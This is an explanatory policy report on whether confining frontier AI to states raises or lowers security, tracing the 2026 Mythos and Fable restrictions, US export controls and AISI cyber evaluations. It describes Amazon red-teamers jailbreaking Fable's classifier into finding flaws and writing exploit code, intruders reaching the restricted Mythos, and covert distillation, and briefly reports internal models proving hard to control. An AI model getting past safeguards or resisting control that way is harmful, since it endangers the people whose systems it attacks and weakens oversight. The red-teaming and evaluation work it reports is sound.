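# Whether restricting frontier AI to states increases or reduces global security

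## What a restriction to states would mean, and whose security is at stake

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. These models write text and software, answer expert questions and carry out long tasks on a computer. Their developers have mostly sold access to anyone who would pay, and some have published the models outright. Some people now argue for state-only access, in which only governments, and those they name, may use a model. The question became practical in April 2026, when the US company Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws in major operating systems, web browsers and encryption libraries, and withheld the model from the public. Elly Rostoum of CEPA, a Washington policy institute, described the resulting choice as one between limiting access to reduce the risk and equipping defenders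 widely because attackers will get such tools anyway. In June the US government began to decide who could use certain models. VandeHei and Allen reported in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (2026) that by 30 November the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI were asking for limits on their own work.

### Flaws, exploits and patches

A software flaw, or vulnerability, is a mistake in a program that lets someone make it do things its makers never intended, such as hand over data or run an intruder's commands. An exploit is a working method of using a flaw to break into a system or disrupt it. Knowing about a flaw does not give you an exploit, because many flaws only crash the program, and turning a crash into a break-in takes further skill. A patch is a correction that removes the flaw. A zero-day is a flaw the software's maker doesn't know about, so no patch exists. The "zero" is the number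 of days the maker has known about the flaw, according to *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, from the US research organisation RAND. Definitions vary slightly, as RAND counts any flaw without a public fix, and *Zero Day Attack*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency NIST, also covers unknown flaws in hardware.

Repairing a software flaw takes several groups of people. *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, from CERT/CC, a Carnegie Mellon University centre that helps organise such repairs, divides the process into six phases. A finder discovers the flaw, then reports it to the vendor (the company or volunteer group that maintains the software) or to a coordinator who passes it on. The vendor checks the report and ranks it against others, then writes and tests a fix. The finder and vendor publish an advisory. Finally, everyone who runs the software has to install the fix,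 including hospitals, banks, town councils and people at home, most of whom had no part in the earlier phases.

People who find a flaw usually keep it private while the vendor works on a fix, but they set a deadline because a vendor under no pressure may leave the flaw open. Anthropic has been giving maintainers 90 days, according to its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*. For flaws it reports from 1 January 2027, it will aim for 30 days if the flaw is serious, 45 if it is not, and seven if attackers are already using it. Once a patch exists, Anthropic will generally wait another 30 days before publishing the full technical details, so that users can install the patch before attackers can use those details. A short deadline makes sense if somebody else is likely to find the same flaw soon, but it gives maintainers less time to write a fix that works.

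Defenders are already short of time, because AI has sped up the discovery of software flaws far more than the work of checking and fixing them. In Anthropic's account of its work on the Firefox browser, one researcher reproduced a bug that Claude had found, two colleagues confirmed it, and the team filed a report with a proposed patch. By then Claude had found fifty more inputs that crashed the browser, and a researcher at Mozilla, which makes Firefox, told the team to send everything in bulk without checking each one. Fixes also seem to lag behind discovery in open-source software, which anyone may inspect and much of which volunteers maintain. By 2 November 2026 Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 projects and knew of patches for 629 of those flaws, about one in eight. Some of the rest had been reported only recently, and maintainers may have fixed others without saying so.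 On the other hand, users may not have installed the patches that were counted. The reports go privately to maintainers first, as Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains, so most of the unpatched flaws should still be unknown to the public.

The patch delay is the time between a defender finding a flaw and the affected systems having the fix installed, and it can be very long. An international analysis involving New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre found that attackers were still successfully exploiting flaws up to two years after they were published. Fixes existed, but organisations had not installed them.

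All of this makes a flaw-finding model dual-use, meaning it can be used for both protection and harm. An attacker and a defender both start by finding a flaw, and their work differs only afterwards, when the attacker writes an exploit and the defender writes a report. RAND lists criminals, militaries and governments among the users of zero-days, along with testers who break into systems to improve their defences. The problem also extends to biology. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review with over 100 expert contributors, notes that several companies added safeguards to the models they released in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices to develop biological weapons. The growing scientific ability behind that worry also makes the models useful in medicine.

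### The ladder of access

"Restricting" a model can mean many things, and it helps to lay them out as a ladder, from the loosest arrangement upwards.

Open weights are the least restricted form of access. The developer publishes the model's parameters, and anyone can download and run the model. Nobody can recall the copies, and users can train the model to drop any refusals the developer built in.

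A public service with safeguards comes next. The model stays on computers that the developer controls, anyone may pay to use it, and filters catch dangerous requests. Fable 5, the public version of Mythos that Anthropic released in June 2026, worked this way. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) describes how the service sent questions that touched on cyberattack, biology or chemistry to an older, weaker model. It did the same with attempts at distillation, the training of a smaller model on a larger one's answers.

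Under vetted access, a developer or a government approves each user, and users can be private parties. The best-known case is Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme to give selected defenders early access to Mythos. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes vetted access for all frontier models. Users would get access according to legitimate need and would have to prove their identity. Their activity would be logged, and they could be cut off.

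At the next level of restriction, the government decides which customers get access. OpenAI at first offered GPT-5.6 Sol only to customers the Trump administration had approved, as O'Brien reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). OpenAI said this should not become "the long-term default". State-only access goes further by excluding private customers, except any that the government names to act with it. *Australia shouldn't try to build its own frontier AI*, from USSC, a research centre in Sydney, raises the possibility of tiers in which the more powerful models go only to national security agencies.

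The top rung is a model that the state builds itself or through a company it has taken over. This rung is odd because ownership does not determine access. A state-built model could be open to everybody, and a private company could build one that only intelligence agencies use. Security researcher Bruce Schneier's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) calls for turning failed AI companies into national laboratories, run under democratic control for the public's benefit. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed that the government hold half of each large AI company, which R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* opposes.

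Most real cases fall between the two extremes, and they change over time. Mythos began under vetted access and within ten weeks had a public version with filters. Staged release is not new. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the London defence institute RUSI, traces it back to 2019, when OpenAI published its early language model GPT-2 in steps. Governments became more involved in 2026. Leicht's *Locked Down* describes how a security official's questions lead to progressively tighter restrictions. The official asks whether anyone can strip the safeguards from a model with open weights, whether a paying customer might find a way round the filters, and whether someone could steal a model from an ordinary data centre. Each question is reasonable, but none of them establishes where the restrictions should stop. Companies have already adopted some restrictions themselves. The Cairo Review's *Will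 Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* argues that once a developer treats its own model as a high-risk capability that needs monitoring and trusted users, corporate control is already close to state control.

Restrictions on AI models differ not only in who may use a model, but also in who decides and by what rule. RUSI contrasts the European Union's AI Act, which gives regulators published powers to examine models, with the US order of June 2026, under which a classified threshold determines which models the government sees early. Two regimes could admit the same users even if only one gave rejected applicants any idea why they were refused.

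The other is the developer's own staff. The America First Policy Institute estimated that in early 2026 the models known only to employees of the top companies were about two months ahead of the public ones. VandeHei and Allen report that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic now think their strongest internal models cannot be safely released, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested giving the government authority to block training or releases. Blocking a release would keep a model from the public without giving it to the state, and the company would still have it. Toh (2026) therefore argues in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* that safeguards must cover risky uses out of public view as well as public releases.

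### Three things called security

People who disagree about restriction often mean different things by security. A government's security includes the safety of its own networks and secrets, and also its ability to read other governments' secrets and disrupt their systems. For ordinary people, security means that hospital computers work, thieves can't empty their bank accounts, and nobody, including their own government, can read their messages. People in other countries need the same protection and mostly run the same software, but they have no vote in the country that controls the model. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on export controls for frontier AI, points out that defenders in allied states will need the same abilities that would justify a restriction. It proposes keeping access open for allied cyber agencies, incident responders and operators of critical infrastructure even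 when general access closes.

Measures that improve one of the three kinds of security often improve the others. A patch for a common operating system protects ministries and households wherever they are. In July 2026 the NSA (2026), the US agency for electronic spying, joined Japanese and Dutch bodies in publishing advice on how to run a programme for receiving reports of security flaws. But the NSA also collects flaws for its own use, which can improve one kind of security while harming another.

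The best-known case is EternalBlue, an NSA exploit for a flaw in Microsoft Windows. Schneier's *Why the NSA Makes Us More Vulnerable to Cyberattacks* cites press reports that the agency used it for more than five years and that a former employee called the quality of the intelligence "unreal". Throughout that time, the agency knew that everyone running the affected versions of Windows, in the United States and abroad, was unknowingly vulnerable. Then a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the exploit, and in May 2017 criminal software named WannaCry used it to spread around the world, locking computers in hospitals, businesses, government offices and homes.

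It is hard to say what was to blame for the damage. Microsoft had issued a patch on 14 March, before the leak, and Defense One (2017) took this as a sign that the intelligence agencies had either disclosed the flaw or failed to keep it secret. It concluded that the NSA's process for disclosing zero-days was not broken, since the damage fell on machines whose owners had not installed the patch. Schneier counters that leaving such a dangerous flaw unpatched for years did not serve national security well either. Both points can be true, because disclosure came too late for many users, and some would have stayed exposed even if it had come earlier. Either way, one government got the intelligence, while Windows users everywhere carried the risk without being asked.

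### The argument for restriction, and the argument against

Put as strongly as a few lines allow, the case for keeping frontier AI in the hands of states runs as follows.

1. The capability can do great harm.
2. A restriction keeps it from the people who would do that harm, for long enough to matter.
3. Defenders lose less from the restriction than attackers do.
4. Governments will use what they alone have to protect the public.
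5. Rivalry between states does not cancel the gain.

Therefore the restriction makes people safer.

Each of these is an empirical claim, to be tested against past restrictions on models and earlier technologies. They are also matters of degree and depend on one another. CFR's *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War to Itself* recounts that the White House's first strategy after Mythos was to let American companies and agencies fix as many flaws as they could before adversaries had similar tools. That plan can work with a temporary restriction, provided that the lead time, the period for which the restriction keeps the capability from those it is meant to exclude, is longer than the patch delay. A six-month lead helps a great deal if repairs take two months, but rather little if they take two years.

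The claim about defenders is easy to overlook, but a hospital's security team will obey a restriction more reliably than a criminal gang will, so a rule meant to keep frontier AI from bad actors could also leave defenders without it. EternalBlue, a US National Security Agency exploit that leaked and was then used in the WannaCry attack, is one reason to examine the claim about governments before accepting it. The conclusion should also specify which people it means, because a restriction could make one country's citizens safer and leave their neighbours worse off.

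Opponents of restriction argue that other developers will soon match the restricted model, so the restriction gains little time. They also argue that, while it lasts, it denies the best tools to most of those who have software to defend. It gives a few agencies and companies a power that outsiders cannot check, and it pushes excluded countries to build or borrow their own models. Schneier, quoted in *'Dangerous' AI Models Are Coming No Matter What*, expected rivals to equal Mythos "within months", with open-source models slightly behind. The Stimson Center adds that guarding models takes effort away from patching and building sturdier systems, though it allows that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos.

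These are also empirical claims, and some have weaker support than others. To support its point that repair is neglected, the Stimson Center cites a proposed $700 million cut to the 2027 budget of the main US civilian cyber security agency. The proposed cut is good evidence of neglect, but much weaker evidence that restricting models caused it or that lifting the restrictions would restore the money.

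## How the US government restricted models in 2026

The Trump administration initially opposed controls on AI models. In May 2025 the Commerce Department said it would drop a Biden-era export rule on AI because the rule "would have stifled American innovation", according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. In June 2026 the department used export law against two of the most capable models in the world, and one of them was unavailable to the public for 18 days.

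### The order of 2 June

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. O'Brien (2026), in *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting*, reported that Trump had postponed a ceremony less than two weeks earlier because he worried that a similar policy would weaken America's technological lead. *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reported that the signed text was almost the same as a leaked draft, except that the government's review of a model was cut from 90 days to 30.

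The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) ordered agencies to set up a review process within 60 days. They were to write a classified benchmark of models' ability to carry out cyber operations. The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, would decide which models scored high enough to be "covered frontier models". A developer could ask whether a model it was still building would qualify. If so, it could give the government access for up to 30 days before anyone else outside the company, and then work with the government to choose the next users, called "trusted partners".

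The 30 days run up to a model's release to trusted partners, not to its public release, as news reports often said. The public release comes later, so the public could wait much longer than a month. The order also directed CISA, the civilian cyber security agency, to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, including covered models "where appropriate", and it set up a clearinghouse for software flaws.

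All of this was voluntary. Under one clause, the order's section on frontier models does not authorise any compulsory licence or advance approval for releasing a model. Just Security pointed out that the president could not lawfully have created such a licence without a statute. But the clause applies only to that section. Officials could still use powers that Congress had already given them for other purposes, and the Commerce Department did so ten days later.

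### The letter of 12 June

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a few Project Glasswing partners.

Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that by Friday officials wanted Fable withdrawn. They talked with Anthropic for hours without reaching an agreement. According to a source at the company, the government called at 1 p.m. and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", which the government did not describe. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived in the early evening, and by about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable.

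Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to obtain a licence before letting any "foreign person", anywhere in the world, use either model. NewsTimes' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of Bloomberg's report, adds that Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties and gave no reason for the restriction.

The order applied to foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, and still allowed Americans to use both models. But it took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. The company therefore switched both models off for every customer, as it explained that night in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

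### Whether using a model is an export

Export lawyers call Lutnick's letter an "is informed" letter. Such letters let the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the Commerce Department's export controls, privately tell a single company that it now needs a licence for some kind of transaction, without first writing a general rule. BIS has used them fairly regularly for chips and chip-making equipment bound for China, and HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) mentions that Nvidia received some in 2025. The chip letters typically concern particular customers or a particular country, whereas the one to Anthropic covered nearly everyone on earth.

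The letter applied to foreigners inside the United States through a rule about "deemed exports". If a company in California shows controlled technology or source code to an engineer on a work visa, the law treats this as an export to the engineer's home country. US citizens and permanent residents don't count as foreign persons.

That rule covers a chatbot only if answering a user's question counts as releasing the technology behind the answer. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that it does, because the user receives text without seeing the model's weights, architecture or source code. BIS explained in 2016 that merely potential access to a technology is not a release. The deemed-export rule also excludes object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though engineers can sometimes work back from it to the source code. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department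 Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, adds three BIS opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, under which using cloud software remotely is not an export. It also notes a bill before Congress that would give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that BIS does not already have it.

Commerce's best answer is probably that access allows distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on Fable's replies and so acquires some of the technology. Anthropic itself has complained of Chinese laboratories doing this, and Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reported that the administration had China in mind. But object code can reveal technology in much the same way, and the rules exempt it. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, was more sympathetic to the government and thought its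 legal authority plausible, though the facts were unclear. Rozenshtein has also suggested that a single answer might count as controlled technology if it contained information necessary to develop a controlled item. But the letter restricted the two models by name and did not mention their answers.

The worldwide scope looks harder to defend than the theory of release. One of the two provisions that Lutnick cited concerns military intelligence services in listed countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that there was a factual basis for concern about those services, given what the models could reportedly do, but finds no precedent for using the provision to ban all foreigners. The other provision allows interim controls on emerging technologies. On 18 June, four House members, two from each party, asked whether the department had carried out the consultation and public notice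 that the statute requires before it uses that power (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls*, 2026).

An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its authority. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, which ended the customer's immediate problem but left the department's reading of the law in place for the next model. Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* explains that export law deals with an identifiable item passing from one party to another, which doesn't match how a model on a server works, as a service that people can use at any time. Courts considered a related question in the 1990s, when the controlled item was encryption software.

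### What Amazon found

The letter gave no reasons, so the government's case comes from what officials said afterwards. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, wrote that a trusted partner had found a jailbreak in Fable, a way of prompting the model past its safeguards. According to Sacks, whose account appears in Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026), the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Amodei refused. Senior officials called the controls a last resort. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a person close to the company replied that officials had presented no details and that Anthropic had never refused to fix anything.

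The partner was Amazon, which backs Anthropic and runs its models on Amazon's own computers. Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable into identifying software flaws and, in one case, writing code that showed how to exploit one. These findings are less alarming than they sound because other models could do the same. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that, in the company's own tests, several weaker models found the same flaws, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Every model Anthropic tested could write the same demonstration, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small, cheap models.

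Anthropic was not a neutral judge of this. One former White House adviser, quoted in IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*, wanted independent testing, not just companies' blog posts. The closest thing to that came from Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief who now works for an AI security company. He reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and saw no risk in Fable that other public models didn't also pose. He told reporters that "pretty much nobody in the cybersecurity industry" saw a factual basis for the action, according to Winnipeg Free Press' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*.

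In *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos* (Hendrix, 2026), Stamos said that Amazon got some prompts past Fable's classifier, the program that filters requests, and that Fable then found individual flaws. Mythos is distinctive because it can work through something as large as the Linux kernel for hours, find many flaws and write complete chains of exploits. Amazon did not claim to have got Fable to do this. Stamos added that GPT-5.5 had no such classifier.

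I would put more weight on these comparisons if officials had published their own evidence, and they may have had some they did not share. A better argument for alarm than the one the government made is that the filter on one of the world's best hacking tools had let something through within three days of release, and Anthropic itself expected someone to eventually find a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. That would be a good reason to test Fable urgently, but a much weaker reason to withdraw it worldwide while other models that could do everything Amazon had demonstrated stayed available.

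Stamos suggested that officials had either panicked over something they did not fully understand or were punishing a company that was out of favour. The Defense Department had designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" earlier that year, after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Sacks denied any connection.

### Lists of approved users

On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 again, without a licence, to the organisations named in an annex and to their foreign employees. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, put the number at more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. Lutnick could change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, which drew on a copy of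 the letter. Fable stayed off for another few days, so Mythos, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first. This order makes sense if what matters is who uses a model, since the government knew who was on the list but could not know who would sign up for Fable.

The same day, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Sol and gave it to about 20 partners. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) said that the company had limited the release, at the government's request, to partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff more bluntly that the government would be "approving access customer by customer", according to Park in *The Federal Gate*. OpenAI had rated Sol below its most serious level of cyber risk. In tests on two web browsers, the model had found flaws and some of the building blocks of an exploit, but had not put together a complete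 working attack by itself.

| From | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | A few Glasswing partners | Anyone | Not yet announced |
| 12 June | No customers | No customers | Not yet announced |
| 26 June | Over 100 approved US organisations | No customers | About 20 approved partners |
| 1 July | Approved US organisations | Anyone | Approved partners |

The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both Anthropic models on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also interrupted more harmless programming work. It also promised the government early access to important new models, prompt warning of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. The old safeguards had prompted the commerce secretary to act, but Anthropic says testers at the department's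 own Center for AI Standards and Innovation examined both the old safeguards and the new ones and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

OpenAI got the go-ahead for a broad launch on 8 July, but the government still had a part in choosing users. In mid-July CNBC reported that the administration was dictating which companies could have the newest models, a choice Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves (story carried in ChinaTechNews, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). A White House official told CNBC that the White House does not approve releases.

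The approved lists for Mythos 5 and Sol represent the same level of access, just below state-only access. The directive of 12 June is harder to classify because it restricted access by nationality. Under it, an American teenager could legally use Fable, but a British engineer at Anthropic could not. The June order comes closest to state-only access because the government would be the only outsider with the model for up to 30 days.

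### A framework the public has not seen

The administration reportedly finished the "voluntary framework" in early August and then declined to publish it. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, by Adam Conner of the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that the government's steps together amount to licensing, even though no single step does. The government now sets the standard a model must meet and decides who gets it early and when the public may have it. Companies have seen what happened to Anthropic, so they are unlikely to test how voluntary the arrangement is. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, had reached much the same view before the framework existed.

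In *The Many Open Questions*, a further analysis for the legal site Lawfare in October, Conner (2026) was still asking which models the framework covered, who had access to the text, and whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework (*Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, 2026).

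The known restrictions were short. Fable was unavailable for 18 days, and Sol's limited preview lasted 12 days before the government approved a wider release. But developers still needed approval, and secrecy makes it hard to tell whether officials are treating everyone alike. Conner imagines a president naming the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election and leaving out its Democratic counterpart. There is no evidence that this has happened, but because the framework is unpublished, there might be none even if it had.

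Many of these critics do want the government to be able to stop a dangerous release. Two days before Lutnick's letter, Amodei had called for compulsory testing by a qualified third party, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*. Anthropic repeated on 12 June that the government should be able to block unsafe models, through a transparent process set out in statute and based on technical facts. Stamos said that when the regulator grounds a Boeing aircraft, Boeing knows which rule it has broken and what it must fix, whereas Anthropic had no written standard to meet. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, wanted remedies in proportion to the problem, since the government had only emergency controls and private pressure to choose from. Conner proposed that Congress grant a temporary power to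 restrict models, with compulsory disclosure and court review.

Keeping the exact benchmark secret is easy to justify, because a developer that knew it could train a model to score just below the threshold, and the questions might be useful to an attacker. Neither reason justifies withholding the names of the officials who decide, how long they have to do it, or how a company or would-be user can appeal.

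### Models that their makers hold back

By the end of the year, the companies were also restricting themselves. On 30 November, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment, though no incident had prompted the delay. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into making AI more capable.

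Six days earlier, Axios had reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI held models far more powerful than their public ones, and that internal tests had shown these models were hard to control. Staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. This would be a tighter restriction than any Lutnick imposed on Mythos, because there would be no access list that a hospital or bank could apply to join. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

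## How long a restriction keeps a capability from attackers

A developer can keep its model restricted for as long as it likes, but attackers may get the same capability elsewhere. A restriction's lead time can end in four ways: a rival developer builds an equally capable model, open-weight models catch up, someone copies the restricted model by training another model on its answers (distillation), or someone steals the model's weights or a login to it.

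Most of these can be roughly dated for Mythos Preview, because the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Mythos and later models the same test.

### The test that Mythos passed first

AISI built "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 machines. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos was the first model to complete all the steps, doing so in 3 of its 10 attempts, and it averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos also solved 73% of a set of expert-level hacking puzzles. No model had solved any puzzles at that level before April 2025.

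The test network is easier to attack than most real ones because nobody defends it, and the model starts with a foothold inside and isn't penalised for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended organisations by itself once it had got into their networks, but AISI could not say how well it would do against well-defended ones. The test also doesn't measure Mythos's ability to find new flaws in browsers and operating systems, which was much of what worried Anthropic. But it can be used to compare the model that Anthropic withheld on 7 April with the models that other people could get later.

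### Three weeks to the first rival

Anthropic expected other companies to take six to 18 months to release a model with similar hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). On 30 April, 23 days after the Mythos announcement, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had completed the network in 2 of 10 attempts. AISI's later *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* puts the figure at 3 of 10, which equals Mythos' result in April. Ten attempts are far too few to distinguish two successes from three, so the two models performed about equally on this test.

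The release of GPT-5.5 didn't quite end the lead time. OpenAI put strict safeguards on the public version and kept the more permissive one for vetted defenders, so a criminal with a subscription would still have needed a jailbreak. The restricted model was also improving. By May, AISI had tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed the network in 6 of 10 attempts. It also completed a second network, which the April version had failed to complete, in 3 of 10.

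Any particular ability may reach attackers within months, but if developers keep restricting each new model, attackers could remain a few months behind for years. How much that lag matters depends on how fast AI is progressing. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks the best models could complete with 80% reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend by a wide margin.

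### Open weights and Kimi K3

Open-weight models matter more to attackers than a rival's public service, because the developer of an open-weight model can't monitor users or cut them off. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two Chinese open-weight models with older closed ones. The better one, Zhipu's GLM-5.2, came out in June. On short hacking tasks, it did about as well as Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On the simulated network, it got as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

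AISI describes this gap as preparation time for defenders. If the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI estimates, an attacker using open-weight models four to seven months behind the frontier would be limited to tasks between a third and a half as long as frontier models could complete. That is a real handicap, but the figure is rough and the doubling estimate predates Mythos.

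The cost of an attack gives defenders little extra protection. A full-length attempt on the network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, although V4-Pro did not get as far. AISI also found that the open models' safeguards barely hindered its testing.

The Chinese company Moonshot AI announced a stronger open model, Kimi K3, on 16 July. A week later AISI and its American counterpart CAISI, part of the Commerce Department, published a joint assessment. They tested Kimi K3 on the simulated network and on ExploitBench, a Carnegie Mellon University test that uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. ExploitBench gives a model a flaw and measures how far the model gets towards a working exploit, from crashing the program to running commands of its choice. The results below come from *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary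 Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

| Measure | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Strongest US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | Well above Kimi K3 |
| Flaws turned into full control of the program | Not stated | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached on the 32-step network | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Network completed | Not stated | 1 of 10 attempts | Up to 7 of 10 attempts |

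Kimi K3 was the first open-weight model in these published tests to complete the network, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. But its one success in ten attempts overstates its ability. It averaged 17 steps, close to the 16 that Opus 4.6 managed and well short of the 22 that Mythos had reached in April. It was weaker still at writing exploits. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so the comparison measures what those models can do, not what a paying customer could easily get from them. Moonshot has since released the weights, as TechInformed reported.

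### Copying the answers or stealing a login

Distillation, which trains one model on another's answers, could shorten the gap by letting a developer learn from a model it could not have built. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that seven Chinese laboratories covertly collected answers from Claude in bulk, using fake accounts and stolen payment details. Anthropic attributes more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone, and over 23 million to Moonshot. In Anthropic's own experiments, distillation could help a model gain dangerous biological or cyber abilities even when the copied answers contained little about those subjects, and the original model's safeguards did not transfer.

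All seven laboratories targeted models that were on general sale. Anthropic saw no attempts to copy Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, as expected, since distillation copies a model through its answers and so requires access to it. This is probably the best evidence that restricting access protects a model in a way that a rule against copying cannot. Anthropic has commercial reasons to complain about distillation and can only count the campaigns it detects, but neither point explains why it saw none against the restricted models.

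Strong safeguards may delay copying too. Zhipu tried to extract hacking skills from Fable, the filtered public version of Mythos, but gave up after Anthropic's filters spoiled the results. Its staff then switched to Opus 4.6 and another American company's top model because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker. One developer's safeguards therefore protect a capability only until another developer sells it with weaker ones. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggested that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 did so badly at exploits. A model trained on another model's outputs could lack the skills that the original's safeguards blocked, but nobody has demonstrated that this explains Kimi K3's results.

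Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*, relays a Bloomberg report that a few members of a private chat group got into the restricted model on the day Anthropic announced it. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. They guessed the model's location from details of Anthropic's past practices, which hackers had taken from another firm. Two weeks later the group still had access and had been using Mythos continuously, though not for cyberattacks. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that its core systems were affected, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*.

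David Lindner, a security chief quoted by Quiroz-Gutierrez, thought this was bound to happen. About 40 companies had access, which probably meant thousands of people. Lindner also concluded that China must already have gained access, which is plausible but a guess. His point about numbers is harder to dispute, because every hospital or software maker that joins a list of approved users brings its own staff, contractors and passwords. Anthropic reported a separate case in which criminals stole a company's Claude credentials and used them for about three weeks to attack other organisations. State-only access would reduce the number of people with logins, but capabilities could still leak, as EternalBlue did from the NSA, even though the agency has more experience than most at keeping secrets.

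A stolen login does less lasting damage than stolen weights. Anthropic can close an account once it notices the intruder, whereas someone with the weights can run the model indefinitely. Neither report of the Mythos breach suggests the group took the weights.

### The lead time in months

Counting from 7 April, the lead time depends on what an attacker needs.

| What became available | When | Time since 7 April |
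|---|---|---|
| Mythos itself, to a few intruders | 7 April | None |
| A public rival at about the same level, with safeguards | By 30 April | 0.8 months |
| Fable 5, the public version of Mythos, with safeguards | 9 June | 2.1 months |
| Public models clearly above the April level, with safeguards | By 23 July | 3.5 months |
| An open-weight model that can sometimes complete the network | Around 27 July | 3.6 months |
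| An open-weight model level with the April version of Mythos | August to November, if the usual gap held | 4 to 7 months |

An assessment by UK AISI and CAISI, dated 23 July and updated in August, mentions four publicly released closed models that had completed the network. The best two did so in 6 and 7 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 for Mythos in April. So public models matched the restricted model's level in under a month and passed it within about three and a half months. They may have passed it earlier, since the assessment's date is only an upper limit.

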